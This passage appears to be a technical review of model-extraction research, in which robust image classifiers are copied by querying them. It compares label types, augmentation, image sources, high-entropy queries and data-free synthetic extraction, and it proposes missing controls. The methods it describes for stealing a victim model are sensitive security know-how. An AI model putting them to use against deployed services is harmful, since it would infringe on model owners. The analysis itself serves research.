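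Yuan and colleagues copied victim models trained with a method that includes adversarial weight perturbation, which nearly eliminates robust overfitting in ordinary adversarial training. This did not consistently help the copies. With a ResNet-18 as the victim model, the copy had 37.73 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 39.51 per cent for the copy of a PGD-trained victim. With a Wide ResNet as the victim model, the copy had 38.13 per cent accuracy, compared with 36.55 per cent for the copy of a PGD-trained victim.

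### Hard and soft labels

Li and colleagues also gave the copier the victim model's scores for all classes. The table compares the resulting ResNet-18 copies with those trained on hard labels. Accuracies are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Method | Labels | Gap, 20-step PGD | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | AutoAttack gap | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Hard | 10.62 | 27.94 | 18.38 | 9.56 | 51.86 |
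| ARD | Soft | 4.08 | 26.98 | 22.98 | 4.00 | 64.10 |
| IAD | Hard | 9.60 | 28.08 | 19.34 | 8.74 | 52.86 |
| IAD | Soft | 6.58 | 24.68 | 18.42 | 6.26 | 58.18 |
| RSLAD | Hard | 8.14 | 28.18 | 21.08 | 7.10 | 53.44 |
| RSLAD | Soft | 6.92 | 24.88 | 17.98 | 6.90 | 60.40 |

Compared with hard labels, soft labels cut ARD's gap by more than half and made its final copy more robust. IAD's gap also narrowed, but only because its best copy was less robust, and its final copy was slightly less robust under AutoAttack. RSLAD's gap hardly changed under AutoAttack, and its best and final copies were both about 3 points less robust. Soft labels raised clean accuracy for all three methods.

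ARD's improvement also held under an ℓ2 attack, which wasn't used in training. Its gap under that attack was 10.44 points with hard labels and 3.44 points with soft labels.

Across all the CIFAR-10 combinations of victim model, copy and method, soft labels gave the smaller gap under PGD in 43 of 48 comparisons. The average gap fell from 7.2 to 3.3 points for ARD, from 8.2 to 5.5 for IAD and from 8.0 to 4.7 for RSLAD. The copy's architecture strongly affected the size of the improvement:

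| Copy's architecture | Average gap, hard labels | Average gap, soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| Wide ResNet | 13.4 | 5.6 |

The Wide ResNet uses the most computation of the four architectures and can probably memorise 5,000 hard labels most easily. Rice and colleagues found that extra width slightly narrowed the gap in ordinary adversarial training on 50,000 photographs. The danger of a large network may therefore be greater when it trains on fewer images, although these four architectures differ in more than size.

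These results fit the label-noise explanation, in which a network loses robustness by becoming fully confident about images that don't justify it. But soft labels didn't remove the decline. ARD's gap under AutoAttack was 0.29 points with soft labels from a different teacher and all 50,000 training photographs, compared with 4.00 here. The number of photographs is the most obvious reason for the difference, but the teachers and training schedules also differed.

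Soft labels worked badly on CIFAR-100. With ARD, the gap shrank from 3.38 to 0.68 points, but the copy had little robustness to lose, as its best robust accuracy fell from 14.80 to 5.04 per cent. Its final clean accuracy also fell, from 31.72 to 13.42 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that a robust victim model's uncertain scores are harder to learn from. Goldblum and colleagues had trained a much better student with ARD on CIFAR-100, so the method can work there with more images and suitable settings.

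### Augmentation and the number of photographs

The robust accuracy of BEST's copy also declined when Li and colleagues turned off the random crops, flips, rotations and noise. It peaked at 22.10 per cent and ended at 19.40, a loss of 12 per cent of the peak. Clean accuracy rose from 65.54 to 70.30 per cent over the same period. Ordinary robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 involves a similar proportional loss of robust accuracy and a similar rise in clean accuracy.

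BEST makes new uncertain examples in every epoch, with or without augmentation. Without augmentation, every version of a photograph lies within 8/255 of the original. A crop or a rotation changes the image far more, so the copied model has less chance to memorise the photograph.

Augmentation isn't enough by itself, because ARD, IAD and RSLAD used the same operations and still lost 8 to 11 points. Li and colleagues don't report results for those methods without augmentation, so it's unclear how much worse they would have done.

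Having few photographs isn't enough to cause a decline either. Li and colleagues varied the copier's set from 1,000 to 5,000 photographs, and larger sets gave BEST's copy higher clean and robust accuracy. They saw no overfitting at the end of training even with very small sets, although they show this only as learning curves. They didn't vary the number of photographs for the methods that declined, which would have been more informative.

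### Photographs from other sources

Li and colleagues also tried BEST with three image collections that match the victim model's training data less closely, and with mixtures. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Each collection supplied 5,000 images, so each mixture had 10,000. They measured robust accuracy against 20-step PGD.

| Images sent to the victim model | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, final | Gap |
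|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.24 | 29.88 | 29.76 | 0.12 |
| STL-10 | 63.48 | 22.62 | 21.86 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.82 | 20.42 | 20.24 | 0.18 |
| SVHN | 40.36 | 15.50 | 15.00 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 73.30 | 33.38 | 32.34 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 and STL-10 | 74.46 | 34.26 | 33.42 | 0.84 |

Less suitable images lowered the copy's robust accuracy by up to half but barely affected the decline from robust overfitting. Much of this loss accompanied a drop in clean accuracy. In all four single-source runs, the best copy's robust accuracy was between 34 and 42 per cent of its clean accuracy.

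SVHN images show house numbers, which the victim model can only label as animals or vehicles. A copy trained on those labels still classified 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Starting from a pre-trained network probably helped.

Adding 5,000 STL-10 photographs to the CIFAR-10 set raised the best robust accuracy by 4.4 points, even though STL-10 alone did much worse than CIFAR-10 alone. The victim model's own training images helped more per image, with 1,000 of them raising robust accuracy by 1.88 points and clean accuracy by 2.64. The mixtures doubled the number of queries per epoch, so the gain doesn't come only from variety.

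All of these runs used BEST with augmentation, the combination with the smallest decline. A poor match between the copier's images and the victim model's training data could still worsen the decline for a copier using ARD or RSLAD.

### High-entropy examples

BEST keeps every altered image within 8/255 of a photograph. Attackers accept such a limit because they want the change to go unnoticed, but a copier doesn't necessarily need to hide anything. Yuan and colleagues therefore dropped the limit. Their high-entropy examples come from repeated steps in the direction that raises the entropy of the copy's prediction:

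$$x^{t+1}=x^{t}+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(f_\theta(x^{t}))\big)$$

Here H is the entropy and f_θ is the copy. The formula lacks the projection that PGD uses to return an image to its permitted range. The main experiments used ten steps of 0.03. If colour values run from 0 to 1, these steps can change a value by 0.3, more than nine times the usual limit.

The extra distance can make a query more informative. In the earlier example, a line of images has a cat at 0.2, a dog at 0.8 and the victim model's boundary at 0.5. If the copier can move each image by only 0.1, it can't query any point between 0.3 and 0.7, so it can't find out where in that range the boundary lies. Without the limit, it can query the point where the copy's prediction is currently least certain.

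Yuan and colleagues included high-entropy examples in their comparison of queries made from CIFAR-100 photographs. These are the results for MobileNetV2 copies:

| Training images | Victim model answers for | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Unaltered image | 34.42 | 22.64 |
| Adversarial examples | Altered image | 35.46 | 21.00 |
| Uncertain examples | Altered image | 48.84 | 14.86 |
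| High-entropy examples | Altered image | 50.12 | 18.98 |

For a ResNet-18 copy, high-entropy examples gave 49.38 per cent clean accuracy and 19.60 per cent robust accuracy, 5.4 and 3.8 points more than uncertain examples. They were also better on both measures with the other network. Yuan and colleagues rank high-entropy examples first by the average of clean and robust accuracy, but adversarial examples produced the most robust copies.

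### Extraction with synthetic images only

The same team then copied the victim model without any photographs. Their method repeats four steps in each of 300 epochs:

1. Assign a class to each of 256 images and start a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures.
2. Adjust the generator and the random numbers for ten rounds, until the current copy tends to recognise the assigned classes. A second term in the loss encourages the batch to cover all classes evenly. This step sends no queries.
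3. Add the 256 finished images to a store.
4. Draw 500 batches from the store, one after another. For each, augment the images, turn them into high-entropy examples, ask the victim model for its top class and update the copy.

This produces 76,800 synthetic images and uses 300 × 256 × 500 = 38.4 million queries, compared with 1 million for a full run of BEST. The next table gives the results for ResNet-18 copies, including runs that used other kinds of query in the fourth step.

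| Training images made from synthetic pictures | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples, answer for unaltered image | 36.15 | 11.87 | 11.43 |
| Adversarial examples, answer for altered image | 67.78 | 28.20 | 27.89 |
| Uncertain examples | 74.24 | 35.00 | 34.41 |
| High-entropy examples | 77.86 | 40.07 | 39.51 |
| (Victim model) | 82.57 | 51.31 | 47.91 |

The best copy came within 5 points of the victim model's clean accuracy and within 8.4 points of its accuracy under AutoAttack. It was about 10 points more robust than BEST's copies made from 5,000 photographs, but it took far more queries.

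Labeling each altered image with the victim model's answer for the unaltered one did little harm with CIFAR-100 photographs but ruined the copy with synthetic images. This is probably because synthetic images may not clearly show anything, so a small change may often change the victim model's answer and make the old label wrong. If so, this is the clearest evidence in the extraction experiments that unsuitable labels can damage a copy. However, the evidence concerns the copy's overall accuracy, not a decline during training.

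Augmentation mattered much less than it did for BEST. Removing the crops, rotations, flips and noise from the fourth step lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.85 points, while removing similar operations from BEST lowered its best result by 8.2 points. The copy probably gets enough variety already from training on 76,800 images instead of 5,000.

Yuan and colleagues halved the query count in three ways. Halving the number of batches drawn per epoch kept all 76,800 images and gave 35.19 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. The other two methods left 38,400 images. Halving the number of epochs gave 34.73 per cent, and halving the batch size gave 36.42 per cent. At this scale, the number of distinct images seems to matter less than how often the copier queries the victim model and updates the copy.

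The figure of 39.51 per cent may slightly overstate how well the method works. When Yuan and colleagues varied the number of rounds in the second step, ten rounds gave that result, while 3, 5, 15 and 20 rounds gave between 36.6 and 37.7 per cent. The results show no trend on either side of ten rounds, which suggests that some of the lead is due to chance. Yuan and colleagues also report only one figure per run, so their results don't show whether robust accuracy had peaked earlier.

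Synthetic images can produce a less accurate copy than far fewer photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues copied an ordinary classifier using images from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Their ResNet-18 copy reached 73.8 per cent clean accuracy with 45,000 synthetic images, but 82.6 per cent with 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Does robustness carry over from clean queries?

In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) sent up to 50,000 resized ImageNet photographs to victim models, recorded the probabilities the models returned, and trained copies on the unaltered photographs. They found that copies of adversarially trained victim models were as robust as the victim models.

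This seems to contradict the results of Li and colleagues, whose copies trained on clean queries had almost no robustness. Soft labels don't explain the difference, because their clean-query copy was even less robust when trained with soft labels, with 1.82 per cent accuracy under PGD at its best checkpoint.

The two teams tested their copies with different attacks. Li and colleagues attacked each copy using that copy's own gradients. According to their discussion, Khaled and colleagues made adversarial examples against the victim model and then tested the copy on them. They suggest that the copy withstands these examples because it was trained on different images, which makes changes designed for the victim model less effective.

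Such a test is weak evidence of robustness in the sense used here. Suppose the victim model is easiest to fool by darkening the background, and the copy by altering the texture of the fur. Darkened images may leave the copy's answer unchanged, but an attacker who computes the copy's gradients would find the texture change at once. A copy could even score as more robust than the victim model on this test because it resembles the victim poorly.

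The victim models also may not have been very robust. Khaled and colleagues generated adversarial examples, added them to the training set and retrained, whereas standard adversarial training generates new examples against the network as it learns. Their SVHN victim models had a clean accuracy of 96.3 to 96.5 per cent, slightly above that of the ordinary model, even when the training perturbations were as large as 0.15, almost five times the usual limit of 8/255. The SVHN network that Rice and colleagues trained at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of only about 90 per cent.

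Khaled and colleagues' copies may still have acquired some robustness. Goldblum and colleagues showed that a student can acquire real robustness from a teacher's probabilities on unaltered images, though the transfer was unreliable and used the original training set. Running PGD directly on the copies would show how robust they were.

### The "robust features" explanation

Li and colleagues blame the decline on "robust features" of adversarial examples, which they define as features that give the correct label a very high confidence score.

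The definition is hard to apply. An attack on the copy is meant to lower the copy's confidence in the correct label, so the high confidence in the definition would have to be the victim model's. But when Li and colleagues explain why soft labels made the copies less robust, they say that robust features make the victim model's predictions more uncertain.

Their own experiments also count against robust features as the main cause. BEST declined without augmentation, although its queries were still uncertain examples. Soft labels more than halved ARD's gap, even though ARD still trained on adversarial examples. In distillation with the full training set, ARD and RSLAD hardly declined, although they trained on adversarial examples throughout. Adversarial queries are therefore neither necessary for a decline nor enough to cause one.

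They may still contribute, since the gaps of BEST and ARD differed by more than 10 points even though both used the same photographs and hard labels. But BEST also queries the victim model on the altered image, which could account for some of the difference. JBDA also queries the victim model, using adversarial examples, and its gap of 3.24 points lies between the other two. However, its attack is weaker, and its copy was much less robust to begin with.

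Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation either. The victim model mislabelled about 17 per cent of unaltered photographs, far more than the error rate of the CIFAR-10 training labels. But networks trained on the CIFAR-10 labels also decline, and BEST's copy didn't, despite learning from the same victim model. The errors may worsen the decline in a copy that memorises each photograph along with its label. ARD with hard labels makes memorising easy, since it shows the copy the same 5,000 photographs 200 times, nearly always with the same fully confident label.

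### Missing controls

Several fairly cheap experiments would help separate these causes:

- **Correct labels on the same 5,000 photographs.** The copier's network would start from the same pre-trained weights and train on the same kind of adversarial examples as ARD, but with the true labels. A gap near 10 points would mean that the victim model's errors hardly matter. A much smaller one would mean that they do.
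- **Random errors.** Replacing 17 per cent of the true labels with randomly chosen wrong ones would show whether the victim model's particular mistakes do more harm than an equal number of arbitrary ones.
- **Two checkpoints of one victim model.** Copies of the best and final checkpoints, made with both hard and soft labels, would show whether the victim model's own overfitting passes to the copy.
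- **Exchanged answers.** ARD could use the victim model's answer for the altered image, and BEST its answer for the unaltered one. This would separate the effect of the images from that of the labels.
- **More photographs with the same number of updates.** Running ARD on 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 photographs would show how the gap depends on variety. The number of updates has to stay fixed, because 200 epochs on the largest set would otherwise include ten times as many as on 5,000 photographs.
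- **Accuracy on the copier's own images.** Li and colleagues report only test accuracy, so a copy whose training had simply become unstable could look the same in their tables as one that had overfitted.

Each experiment would also need several repeats. Gaps of 8 to 10 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the differences of less than a point between BEST's gaps with different image sources.
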